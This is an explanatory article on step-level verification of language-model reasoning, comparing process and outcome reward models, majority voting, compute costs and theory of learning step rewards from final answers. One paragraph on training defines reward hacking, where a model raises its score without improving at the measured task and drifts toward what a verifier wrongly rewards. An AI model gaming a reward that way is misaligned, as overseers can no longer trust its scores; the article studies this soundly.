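# When step-level verification helps reasoning: readable steps and a usable standard of correctness

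## What is step-level verification, and why might it help?

Step-level verification means judging each step of a language model's written reasoning, not only its final answer. Language models solve more problems when they write out their working before they answer, and someone can then check that working. Researchers use these checks to pick the best of several solutions, steer a model partway through a problem, and train models to reason better.

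Suppose three boxes hold 12 pens each, 6 of the pens are broken, and a model is asked how many still write. It answers "3 × 12 = 38; 38 − 6 = 30". The right answer is 30, so anyone who compares only the last number with an answer key accepts this solution. But 3 × 12 is 36, and 38 − 6 is 32. Both steps are wrong, and the errors happen to cancel. Someone who checks each step rejects the solution at the first step.

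### Who checks what

The *generator* is the model that writes the solutions, and the *reasoning trace* is the intermediate steps it writes before its final answer. Ordinary prose doesn't mark where one *step* ends and the next begins, so researchers impose a convention. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their generator to put every step on a new line. The *verifier* is the person, program or other model that judges a step or a whole solution.

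*Outcome supervision* gives feedback only on the final answer, while *process supervision* gives feedback on each step. The pen solution earns full marks under outcome supervision and none under process supervision. Process supervision also takes much more work. Where an answer key exists, a program can compare two numbers with almost no effort, whereas Lightman and colleagues needed people to read the steps, and their training set had about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. For most of the project, the labellers stopped at the *first error*, the earliest incorrect step in a trace. This kept the work manageable, since anyone who judges a solution by reading it already has to find a mistake before calling it wrong.

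An answer key covers only problems that somebody has already solved, so researchers train models to estimate correctness on new ones. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) predicts whether a solution's final answer is right. A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step, usually with an estimated probability that the step is correct. Some PRMs output the score directly. Others first write a critique of the step, a design that *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls generative.

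### From step scores to one score

A PRM gives a three-step solution three scores, and comparing two solutions takes one number for each. Say the scores are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.40. One rule multiplies them:

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.40 ≈ 0.37

If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is free of errors. The other common rule is to use the lowest score, here 0.40, on the idea that a solution is only as good as its weakest step.

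The choice between the product and the minimum hardly matters for short solutions, but it can matter for long ones. Twenty steps that each score 0.95 have a product of 0.36, so a solution with no suspicious steps ranks slightly below the three-step solution with the dubious ending. Under the minimum rule, the long solution scores higher, 0.95 to 0.40. Lightman and colleagues tried both rules and found little difference. With their preferred treatment of ambiguous steps, the product led to a right answer on 78.2% of test problems and the minimum on 77.6%. They describe the product's bias against solutions with more steps as slight. The bias would be much larger on much longer traces, since 200 steps at 0.95 have a product of less than 0.0001.

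### Three uses

The simplest use of a verifier is to choose among finished solutions. In *best-of-N*, the generator writes N solutions to the same problem, the verifier scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, applied this to grade-school problems with N = 100 and a verifier that learned only from final answers. It improved accuracy about as much as a generator 30 times larger would have. With their smaller model, accuracy rose up to about 400 samples and then fell. They attribute the fall to larger sets of solutions including some with errors that the verifier misses.

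To be useful, a verifier also has to outperform *majority voting*, a simpler method that samples many solutions and takes the most common final answer without a verifier. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method for written reasoning. With 40 samples per problem, it raised one large model's accuracy on the same grade-school problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method relies on the idea that correct solutions tend to agree with each other more than wrong ones do.

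Sometimes several wrong attempts reach the same answer. Suppose five attempts at the pen problem end in 32, 32, 32, 30 and 24, because three of them contain 3 × 12 = 38 and then subtract correctly. Majority voting picks 32. If a verifier scores the five solutions at 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.05, best-of-N picks 30. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) combined the two methods by adding up the verifier's scores for each final answer and choosing the answer with the largest total. Here the total is 0.45 for 32 and 0.90 for 30, so the combined method also picks 30.

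A good verifier helps most when correct solutions are rare. Lightman and colleagues show a trigonometry problem that their generator solved about once in a thousand attempts, and their process reward model (PRM) ranked a correct solution first out of 1,860. They chose the example to showcase the PRM, but majority voting would have had very little chance of finding that answer.

A verifier can also guide the search before any solution is finished. The generator proposes several candidates for the next step, the PRM scores them, and the generator continues from the best one. Beam search, a more cautious version, keeps several partial solutions at each step. Searching this way can avoid building on a wrong step, but a single early misjudgement can discard a good line of reasoning. In early experiments by Uesato and colleagues, selecting after every step raised the final-answer error by 1 to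 2% compared with ranking complete solutions.

The third use is training the generator itself. In reinforcement learning, the generator attempts problems, each attempt earns a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-reward text more likely. An outcome reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A process reward adds up scores for the steps, so a solution can earn credit along the way. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes process rewards as denser feedback that is harder to collect and, if badly specified, easier to hack. *Reward hacking* means raising the score without doing better at what the score was meant to measure. Training is therefore a harsher test of a verifier than ranking, because it changes the generator, which drifts towards whatever the verifier wrongly rewards.

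### Why check the steps at all?

The case for process supervision rests on two benefits. One is that it locates the error. If a twenty-step solution ends in the wrong number, a reward model can learn from an outcome label only that something went wrong, and it has to compare many such solutions to work out what. It can learn from step labels that the first eleven steps were fine and the twelfth was not. Lightman and colleagues believe this explains their PRM's strong results. The argument is strongest for hard problems, where nearly every attempt contains an error and another "wrong" label therefore adds little information.

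The other benefit is catching a *right answer by wrong steps*, a solution whose final answer is correct although at least one step is not. The pen solution is invented, but Uesato and colleagues give a real example. A man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The model calculated 6 masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and got the correct answer, 12. It had been trained with rewards for final answers alone, so nothing in its training had discouraged the false step.

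Stronger models do this too, though usually in a milder way. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions by three frontier models to hard physics questions and looked for the first false step in each. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step. Eight of these errors were in a line of thought that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation too small to change the result. The argument for the answer failed in only two cases. One of those questions asked, among other things, whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model correctly said down, but argued from the amplitude, which is a different quantity.

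Other counts are higher. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models read solutions to problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition for school students. For one model, the panel flagged an average of 0.99 defects (0.17 fatal) per solution when the answer was right and 4.86 (2.31 fatal) when it was wrong. These are models' opinions of other models' work, so the absolute numbers deserve some caution, but the gap suggests that the flags reflect real differences between the solutions. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether reasoning sticks to a supplied text, 49.5% of traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer, compared with 22% (24 of 107) of the flawed physics solutions. One reason for the high share in *GRACE* is that a model can ignore the text and still answer correctly from something it memorised.

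Right answers reached by wrong steps are common, but the value of catching them depends on what the solutions are for. A strict step check on the 154 physics solutions would reject 24, though in 22 of those the argument still held despite the error. Rejecting them hurts someone who only wants the answer, but probably not a teacher who wants to show the working to a class or anyone who plans to reuse the reasoning on a problem without an answer key.

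Opinion on process supervision has shifted several times. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues found it about as good as outcome supervision for getting correct final answers on grade-school math problems, and in 2023 Lightman and colleagues found it clearly better for training verifiers on competition mathematics. Then in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong reasoning model by rewarding correct final answers, and its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists process reward models (PRMs) among its unsuccessful attempts. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe rewards from checkable answers as now a standard foundation for training in mathematics and code. These rewards don't suit every task, since a proof may have no final number to compare with an answer key. By November 2025 another DeepSeek team, Shao, Luo and colleagues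 (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, had trained a verifier to look for flaws in the argument itself. PRMs also remain in use, and *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls them a central component of methods that spend extra computation at answer time.

### Two conditions

Both benefits have conditions. A verifier can locate an error only if it can follow the steps and there is a fact of the matter about which steps are wrong.

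*Legibility* is how easily a given verifier can follow and check a trace. A pharmacist who can't read a doctor's handwriting can't check the prescribed dose, even if she knows the correct dose and would spot an error in print. A colleague who has worked with that doctor for years might read the same prescription without trouble, so legibility depends on the verifier as well as the trace. Similarly, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of the model in *DeepSeek-R1*, sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single reasoning trace, which a bilingual reader can follow but most others can't.

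*Definability* is whether there is a standard by which competent judges would label a step the same way. For example, two friends of the groom might go through a draft wedding speech line by line and understand every word, yet disagree about the joke about the stag weekend. One wants to cut it, and the other thinks it is the best thing in the speech. Reading more carefully won't settle the disagreement, and a model trained on their labels would learn one friend's taste or a mix of both.

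Some tasks, such as arithmetic, have a usable standard of correctness, while others, such as writing a wedding speech, don't. Much reasoning falls in between, even in technical subjects. Yeadon and colleagues had physicists review most of the solutions in their study and had two AI models review all of them in a structured debate. The two reviews agreed on whether a solution contained an error 79.3% of the time. When both identified a first false step, it was the same step in 51.4% of cases. That is well above the 15.1% expected from chance, but low for a subject in which most people would expect a step to be simply right or wrong.

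## How much does it help where steps are short, readable and easy to judge?

School mathematics is close to ideal for step-level verification. Most steps take a line or two, an educated reader can follow them, and two readers will usually agree on which ones are wrong. But nearly every problem also comes with an answer key, which makes outcome supervision a strong baseline for step-level verification to beat.

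### Grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison. They trained on about 7,100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with solutions written by people, and tested on 1,319. All their models started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model.

One of the two main generators was trained to imitate the human solutions line by line, which counts as process supervision because the generator is trained to copy every step. The other was given only five worked examples. It then wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, a program discarded the ones with wrong answers, and the generator trained on the rest. This cycle was repeated.

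The two generators were about equally good at getting the answer. With majority voting over 96 solutions, the answer-only generator got 23.5% of the test problems wrong and the imitator 22.3%. When an outcome reward model (ORM) weighted the votes, the error rates fell to 16.6% and 14.8%. Both results used an ORM, so they compare ways of training a generator, not verifiers. Keeping the imitator and replacing its ORM with a process reward model (PRM) compares the verifiers, and this lowered the error rate from 14.8% to 14.1%, or about nine problems out of 1,319.

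The quality of the reasoning differed more. For each model, human raters looked for wrong steps in solutions to 200 problems that the model had answered correctly. Uesato and colleagues report wrong steps in at least 12.4% of these solutions when the generator was trained by reinforcement learning on answers alone, compared with 3.8% for their best process-based method.

That gap is uncertain. The 12.4% is an average over raters who often disagreed. If an error counts only when both raters marked it, the figure is 2.1%, and if one rater is enough, it is 22.8%. The corresponding range for the 3.8% is 0.5% to 7.1%, so the two ranges overlap. The 12.4% also comes from the generator that started from five examples. Another generator first imitated the human solutions and then trained on answers alone. When an ORM chose among its solutions, only 3.7% of the right answers came with a wrong step.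 Most of that improvement came from the verifier, since the same generator's figure was 12.1% when majority voting replaced the ORM.

This is odd, because the ORM was never trained on step labels. Uesato and colleagues found that the scores it produces after each step agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the right answer internally. They also warn that the result may not hold in subjects where wrong steps often lead to right answers.

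The PRM began as a copy of the trained ORM, which was already decent at judging steps, and then learned from 1,560 solutions with step labels. That starting point helps explain why the PRM added so little.

Both verifiers were useful for deciding when not to answer. Uesato and colleagues cut the error rate on the problems they answered from 14.1% to 2.7% by declining the 30% with the lowest PRM scores. The ORM gave a similar fivefold reduction.

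### Competition problems

A year later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with harder problems, a stronger generator and far more labels. The problems came from MATH, a dataset of school competition mathematics, and the generator was a version of GPT-4. It produced 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and choosing the one the PRM ranked first gave the 78.2% accuracy mentioned earlier. The ORM did only slightly better than majority voting. The PRM beat both, and its lead grew with the number of solutions per problem.

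The PRM outperformed the ORM at every level of difficulty. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM got slightly worse as the number of solutions rose, as Cobbe and colleagues had also seen, while the PRM held steady on the same pool of solutions.

Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that the large-scale result isn't a fair test of process supervision, because the two verifiers were trained on different solutions. The people labelling steps mostly saw solutions that the current PRM had rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The ORM was trained on 100 randomly chosen solutions per problem, a set about ten times as large. Its labels also marked solutions as correct when they reached the right answer through wrong steps.

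Removing these differences would have taken many more human labels than they could afford, so they used the large PRM in place of human labellers to train small models, which had about 200 times less compute behind their initial training. For each problem, they sampled between 1 and 200 solutions from a small generator, then trained three verifiers on the same solutions. The first verifier got the large PRM's label for each step up to the first error. The second got one label per solution, "correct" if the large PRM labelled no step wrong and "incorrect" otherwise. The third got one label per solution from the answer key.

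This design separates the two benefits of checking steps. The large PRM supplies both the step labels and one set of single labels, so a gap between the verifiers trained on them shows the value of knowing where the error is. The other set of single labels comes from the answer key, which, unlike the large PRM, can't reject a right answer reached by wrong steps. A gap between the two single-label verifiers therefore mainly shows the value of catching those solutions.

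Each verifier then chose the best of 500 solutions. The verifier trained on step labels did best at every training set size, and training on the large PRM's single label per solution worked noticeably better than training on labels from the answer key. Both benefits were real, at least in this setting. The final scoring used true answers, so the verifier trained on step labels couldn't score higher merely by matching the large PRM's judgments. But the experiment doesn't show that step labels are worth the cost of collecting them, since the large PRM was itself trained on the full set of human labels.

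Lightman and colleagues also tested the large verifiers on exams too recent to be in the generator's training data. Three were Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and the others were the AMC 10 and AMC 12 mathematics competitions. Each verifier picked one of 100 solutions to each question.

| Exam | Questions | Majority voting | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
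| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The samples are small (the PRM's lead over voting in calculus is three questions), but the PRM came first on every exam. The ORM did worse than plain voting on all three AP exams. Its total is higher than voting's only because of the AMC, where most of the generator's attempts failed and voting did badly. It's also a little surprising that a verifier trained on mathematics did well in chemistry.

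### Does the amount of data explain the disagreement?

Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and the earlier one by Uesato and colleagues to the amount of data. They had step labels on 75,000 solutions, about 48 times as many as Uesato's team. In their small-scale experiments, a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, which is roughly the comparison Uesato's team had made. That team's ORM had learned from about 680,000 solutions (96 for each training problem), more than 400 times the number with step labels.

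The arithmetic is consistent with the explanation, but no one has run the most direct test, which would be to collect tens of thousands of step-labelled solutions to grade-school problems and see whether a gap opens. It might not, because the ORM already agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time on those problems, leaving less room for extra labels to help than on competition problems.

Later experiments give the explanation partial support. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of verifier under one protocol in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. In mathematics, a PRM that outputs scores directly and was trained on Lightman and colleagues' human step labels again beat the equivalent ORM. The advantage disappeared across 14 subjects, where another language model had written the step labels. Because the subjects and the labeller changed together,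 this result doesn't show which change mattered more.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, found that adding step labels did not further improve a model they had trained only on outcomes. Those labels were automatic estimates, which are cheaper but noisier than human judgements, so more accurate labels might still help.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*. They trained a PRM on a random fifth of the human labels from Lightman and colleagues, still roughly ten times as many as Uesato and colleagues had. They compared it with a verifier trained on final answers and with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a public PRM trained on much more step data. They used each of the three to choose among solutions to the same 500 MATH problems, and the table gives the average accuracy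 over pools of 8 to 128 solutions.

| Generator | One solution, no verifier | PRM, a fifth of the human labels | Answer-trained verifier | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 43.6% | 57.2% | 60.5% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0% | 74.6% | 75.5% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 65.8% | 76.0% | 77.9% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.4% | 80.8% | 84.1% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.2% | 79.9% | 83.2% | 82.4% |
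| Qwen3 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 51.6% | 46.0% | 62.4% | 61.0% |
| Average | 64.4% | 69.1% | 73.9% | 74.1% |

The PRM with fewer labels did worse than the answer-trained verifier on every generator, while the PRM with more labels matched it. More step data went with better selection, as the explanation predicts, but the two PRMs also differ in size and in where their labels came from. The table shows no clear advantage for step labels, even when there are many of them.

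Part of the reason may be that a verifier works best on the kind of solution it was trained on. Lightman and colleagues used the same generator for the labelled solutions and the test. Gan and colleagues trained a PRM on labels for that generator's 2023 solutions, then used it on solutions from six other models. For the last generator in the table, the PRM chose solutions less accurately than random selection. Anyone with an answer key can label a new generator's solutions overnight, but human step labels remain tied to the model that wrote the solutions.

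Gan and colleagues also built a verifier that can learn from step labels, answer labels or both. When choosing among finished solutions, it scored 72.0% with step labels alone, 74.2% with answer labels alone and 74.4% with both, so adding step labels to answer labels made almost no difference. Adding them helped much more on ProcessBench, which tests finding the first wrong step. There the verifier scored 58.3 with step labels alone, 56.2 with answer labels alone and 65.8 with both. Testing a verifier only on how well it ranks whole solutions by final answer can therefore miss a real improvement in finding errors.

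### Do stronger generators still benefit?

The generators of 2022 and 2023 wrote fairly short solutions. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write long traces that include failed attempts, corrections and restarts. *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a PRM could still help such models. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, another reasoning model from early 2025, generated solutions to competition problems, and the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM chose among 8, 16, 32 or 64 of them.

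They conclude that current PRMs often do worse than majority voting on models like these. Their table supports the weaker claim that the PRM made almost no difference. In 24 comparisons, covering two generators, three competitions and four pool sizes, the PRM and voting tied 17 times, voting won five and the PRM won two. With 64 solutions, they tied every time. Two of the three competitions were different years of AIME, which has 30 problems a year, so one problem moves those scores by 3.3 points, and most of the gaps are about one problem.

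The methods tied even though both had room to improve. On 93.3% of the AIME 2025 problems, at least one of QwQ-32B's 64 solutions was right, but both methods chose a right answer on only 76.7%. On five of the 30 problems, neither method found the right answer even though it was in the pool.

More likely, the generators had become better judges than the verifier. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.5 on ProcessBench and QwQ-32B scored 83.7, while the large PRM scored 78.3. When each model scored its own solutions instead, it usually matched voting or beat it by a problem or two. Self-scoring was still very unreliable on hard problems. On one, QwQ-32B approved 55 of its 64 solutions, but only two of those were right.

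Long traces may also hurt. Lee and colleagues argue that errors in step scores compound as a trace gets longer. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of good steps, independently each time. A valid ten-step solution then has an 82% chance of having every step accepted, but a valid hundred-step solution has only a 13% chance. PRMs that stop at the first error also give no credit when a trace later recovers from it.

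Gan and colleagues tested that last idea directly. After every step, their verifier estimates whether an earlier error still stands or the new step has repaired it. Removing the repair option lowered the verifier's accuracy at choosing solutions from 74.4% to 73.6%, and reduced performance by 3.3 points when the verifier guided a search. The effect is modest, though it may be larger on problems that need longer traces.

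Verifiers seem to help strong generators more reliably when they adjust the vote instead of replacing it. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, sampled 32 solutions per problem from a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. On AIME 2025, a single solution was right 51.9% of the time, and voting raised this to 66.6%. Choosing the solution the verifier scored highest gave 60.8%. Adding up the verifier's scores for each answer, as Uesato and colleagues had done, gave 68.8%.

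Their verifier was trained on final answers, so the result is not specific to PRMs. But other papers report the same pattern. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) includes newer competitions, including AIME 2026, and describes weighted voting as noticeably more robust than taking the solution an ORM scores highest. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), taking the reward model's top-scored solution worked best with few solutions, plain voting improved as the number grew, and weighted voting was best overall.

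Lightman and colleagues also tried weighted voting, and it made no noticeable difference to their PRM's performance. The two findings are compatible because voting can improve on a mediocre verifier, especially when the pool is large, but adds little to one that is already much better than the vote.

*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a contrary result. It tested a PRM on logical reasoning, with eight solutions per problem from a Llama or a Qwen model, and on average the PRM's choice beat majority voting for both. However, the Llama generator was an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, much weaker than DeepSeek-R1, and eight solutions is a small sample for voting. The result is good evidence that PRMs can still help some models, but it doesn't overturn the finding about reasoning models. That finding rests on tiny test sets and one PRM, and a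 verifier as capable as the generator might well do better.

### Would the same compute buy more by sampling?

The comparisons so far give each method the same number of solutions. This favors the verifier, because checking uses compute that could have produced more solutions to vote on.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, worked out the trade for verifiers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Suppose a generator writes S solutions and the verifier checks each one V times, and suppose one check takes λ times as much text as one solution. If the same model does both jobs, the total cost, counted in solutions, is

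S × (1 + λV)

The fine-tuned verifier generated about twice as much text as the generator, so λ = 2. Checking a solution 32 times therefore takes as much compute as generating 64 more solutions. Four solutions checked this way take as much compute as 260 unchecked ones.

On MATH problems with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the verifier appeared to match majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. Once Singhi and colleagues included the compute used for the checks, it needed eight times as much compute to match voting. Its best result was 3.8% better than voting's best, but took 128 times the compute. With QwQ-32B on AIME 2025, verification needed four times the compute to match voting and 16 times to improve on it by 2.5%.

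Voting eventually stops improving, however, and in the Llama experiment it levelled off at around 128 solutions. Verification also helped more on hard problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30% on the hardest level of MATH. It therefore makes sense to sample more solutions first, and to add written checks once extra votes have stopped helping, if the problem is worth the extra compute. Even then, Singhi and colleagues found that as the compute budget grows, the number of solutions should rise faster than the number of checks per solution.

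These verifiers give one verdict on each complete solution. A PRM that writes a separate critique of each step can use even more compute, since the amount grows with the number of steps as well as the number of solutions. *GICA* (Amiri, V and colleagues) reduces this compute by choosing which steps to check. The method shares information between related steps and looks for the best few candidates without examining everything. It matched the accuracy of checking every step and used 4.6 times fewer verifier calls than competing adaptive methods.

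Verifiers that output only a score use far less compute than those that write critiques. Montgomery and colleagues measured the compute for 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem. Scoring them all added 2% to the compute used to generate them, whereas having a model write one critique of each added more than 150%. Even the small gain from weighted voting is worth an extra 2%.

The 2% depends on a small verifier, though. The verifier had 1.5 billion parameters to the generator's 32 billion, and it read only the final write-up, not the long reasoning before it. A model uses roughly as much computation to read a word as to write one, although it reads much faster because it can process many words at once. A 72-billion-parameter PRM that read every word of a 32-billion-parameter generator's trace would therefore use over twice as much computation as the generator did. Direct scoring takes little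 computation when the verifier is small or the text is short, but a strong generator is likely to outclass a small verifier.

Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate step checker in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* Their system rewrites a model's answer as a chain of steps, each with a stated justification, and other models judge the steps. It gives an answer only if the chain passes. On 100 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA dataset, the model's first answers were right 56.3% of the time. The system passed 35% of attempts, and 87.6% of those answers were right.

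That is a large improvement in reliability, but each problem used about as much output text as eight and a half ordinary solutions. Gupta and colleagues therefore tested majority voting with eight solutions, accepting an answer only when enough of them agreed. Voting also answered 35% of the questions, and 82.9% of its answers were right. Its accuracy differed from the step checker's by 4.8 points (95% interval −8.2 to 18.5), so the experiment doesn't show which method is better. With 30 solutions, voting answered 41% of the questions and got 92.7% of those right, using about one and a half times as much total text as the step checker. On MATH problems, where more than 93% of the models' first answers were already right, checking gained at most 4.8 points and left at least 13% of attempts without an answer.

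The step checker also produces an argument that someone can read, which a vote does not. Gupta and colleagues asked outside language models to review the arguments that had passed, without showing them the answer key. The reviewers accepted between 61.0% and 67.6% of these arguments, depending on how the reviews were combined. In 25 of the 105 cases, the answer was right but the main reviewer rejected the argument for it. No human checked these rejections, so some may be the reviewer's mistakes.

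## Could checking only final answers teach the same thing?

Training on final answers matched or beat training on step labels in several of these experiments, which is surprising because a final answer carries little information about any single step.

Suppose a solution has 20 steps, each step has a 90% chance of being right regardless of the others, and any error makes the answer wrong. The answer is then right 12.2% of the time (0.9²⁰). Getting a particular step right raises that chance only to 13.5% (0.9¹⁹), because the other 19 must also be right. A right answer shows that all 20 steps were right. But most answers are wrong, and a wrong answer raises the chance that a given step was faulty only from 10% to 11.4%. Working out which steps to credit or blame for the answer is called the *credit-assignment problem*.

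More data helps if the same doubtful step appears in many solutions. None of those solutions succeed if the step is wrong, but 13.5% do if it is right, so after 21 solutions without a success it is fairly safe to call the step wrong. A single step label would have shown whether the step was right. For solutions with 100 steps and the same accuracy per step, the same test takes about 100,000 solutions.

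### Learning step rewards from totals

That test wastes information by looking at one step in isolation, because different solutions share steps. A shopper who never sees a price tag can still work out the price of milk from the totals of enough different baskets. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved a similar result for reasoning in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, provided the data is varied enough.

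In their model, a solution passes through a series of states, each step earns a reward, and the rewards add up to a total. The learner has a fixed collection of past attempts. It sees the reward for every step under process supervision, but only the total under outcome supervision.

*Coverage* measures how well the past attempts represent the steps a better model would take. Each possible step has a ratio: how often the better model takes it divided by how often it appears in the data. The largest ratio is the coverage number C, and a smaller C means better coverage. Suppose each of 20 steps offers two moves, past attempts chose between them by coin toss, and the best model always picks the first. Each good move appears in half the attempts, so C is 2. For whole solutions, C is about a million (2²⁰), because the best model's full sequence appears only once in about that many attempts.

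The theorem needs only the smaller number. With n attempts of H steps each, and N candidate reward functions to choose from, the error in predicting how well a new model would score is at most of the order of

H^(3/2) × √(C × log N / n)

The number of attempts needed for a given accuracy therefore grows no faster than H³. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the attempts needed by at most eight, whereas in the coin-toss example the whole-solution ratio would grow a million-fold from 20 steps to 40. Standard methods that learn from step rewards also need more attempts as C grows. Outcome supervision is thus harder than process supervision by at most a *polynomial factor*, which here means a fixed power of the number of steps.

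The method behind the theorem fits a reward to every step so that the totals match the data, then passes the fitted rewards to any algorithm that expects step rewards. However, errors in the fitted rewards can cancel. The fit might overrate one step by 0.3 and underrate a later one by 0.3, and every total would still match the data. A new model that took only the overrated step would then get too high a score.

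The proof shows that this can't happen much at states that are common in the data. Many routes lead into such a state and many lead out, and the route taken afterward doesn't depend on the route taken before. If the error varied between routes into the state, no single error afterward could cancel it for all of them, and some totals would be visibly wrong. The error before the state must therefore be nearly the same for every route, and the error afterward must offset it. States that are rare in the data can still have bad estimates, but the new model reaches them at most C times as often as they occur in the data.

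If a language model's state is the whole text so far, two solutions never share a state again once they differ by a word. The last state then contains the entire solution, so C becomes as large as the whole-solution ratio. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss direct preference optimization, a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The theorem's guarantee is useful for written reasoning only if partial solutions that have established the same facts can count as the same state.

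### Turning answers into step rewards

Jia and colleagues also consider a learner that can ask a model to finish partial solutions and check the answers. The learner can then estimate the *prefix success probability*, the chance that the model reaches the right answer when it continues from a given point. In written reasoning, the *advantage* of a step is how much the step raises or lowers that probability.

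They prove that the advantage can serve as a process reward. A model that earns the highest expected total advantage also has the highest expected score on the original task, whichever model finished the partial solutions. The reason is that the changes add up to the difference between the end and the start. Here are two invented three-step solutions to the same problem:

| | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Sum of probabilities after each step | Sum of advantages |
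|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 (right) | 1.6 | +0.5 |
| Solution B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 (wrong) | 1.8 | −0.5 |

Every right solution to this problem earns a total of +0.5 and every wrong one −0.5, regardless of the intermediate steps. Adding up the raw probabilities instead would reward the wrong solution more. Jia and colleagues construct a problem in which the model that maximizes this sum of raw probabilities scores below the true best model by at least a third of the maximum score.

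The theorem is about where training should end up, so it doesn't show that advantages get it there faster. It also depends on good estimates, and estimation errors matter more as solutions get longer. A step with a high advantage can still be invalid, since a false step can make the right answer more likely.

Training only on final answers can also produce a verifier that checks steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* analyses verifiers that write out their thoughts before predicting whether a solution is right. If the predictions are accurate, those thoughts must contain information about the individual steps, as long as the verifier can't guess the outcome from a shortcut in the solution and the outcome depends largely on whether the steps are correct. This may be why the outcome reward model (ORM) that Uesato and colleagues trained on grade-school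 problems was so good at judging steps.

### Results that favour step labels

Two works from 2026 are less encouraging about using answers alone. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) compares how many solutions it takes to train a verifier to a given accuracy when the labels cover only the final answer and when they cover each step. It states that the ratio of answer-labelled to step-labelled solutions needed grows as n/log n for solutions of n steps. Training on answer labels would therefore take about 6.7 times as many solutions as training on step labels for 20-step solutions, and 21.7 times as many for 100-step solutions.

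The argument uses n generators that are equally likely to reach the right answer, each with a weak spot at a different step. Step labels show where the weak spot is, but a learner with only the answers has to search for it. The gap therefore exists only if generators can reason differently and still produce the same distribution of answers. Guo calls this condition chain non-redundancy and expects almost all practical models to satisfy it.

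The n/log n ratio is not firmly established. The theorem gives an upper bound on the error with step labels and a lower bound without them, but for large training sets the two bounds are almost the same size, so comparing them doesn't produce a factor of n/log n. The only experimental support is one measurement on MATH problems, with an average of 14.3 steps. The measured ratio was 4.8, compared with a prediction of 5.4, or 4.1 after correcting for mistakes in the labels. One measurement can't confirm how the ratio changes with the number of steps, and n/3 would fit it just as well.

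Emadi (2026) derives a harsher limit in *The Critical Horizon*. In the 20-step example, each later step has a 10% chance of spoiling a sound solution, and a spoiled solution is no better than one that went wrong earlier. An early step's effect on the final answer therefore shrinks with each step that follows. If at most a fraction η of the remaining effect survives each step, the number of answers needed to judge a step grows at least as fast as (1/η)^k, where k is the number of steps after it. In the example, η is 0.9.

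For a given number of solutions n, this sets a *critical horizon*, the greatest distance from the answer at which a learner can still judge a step:

ln(n × Δ²) / ln(1/η)

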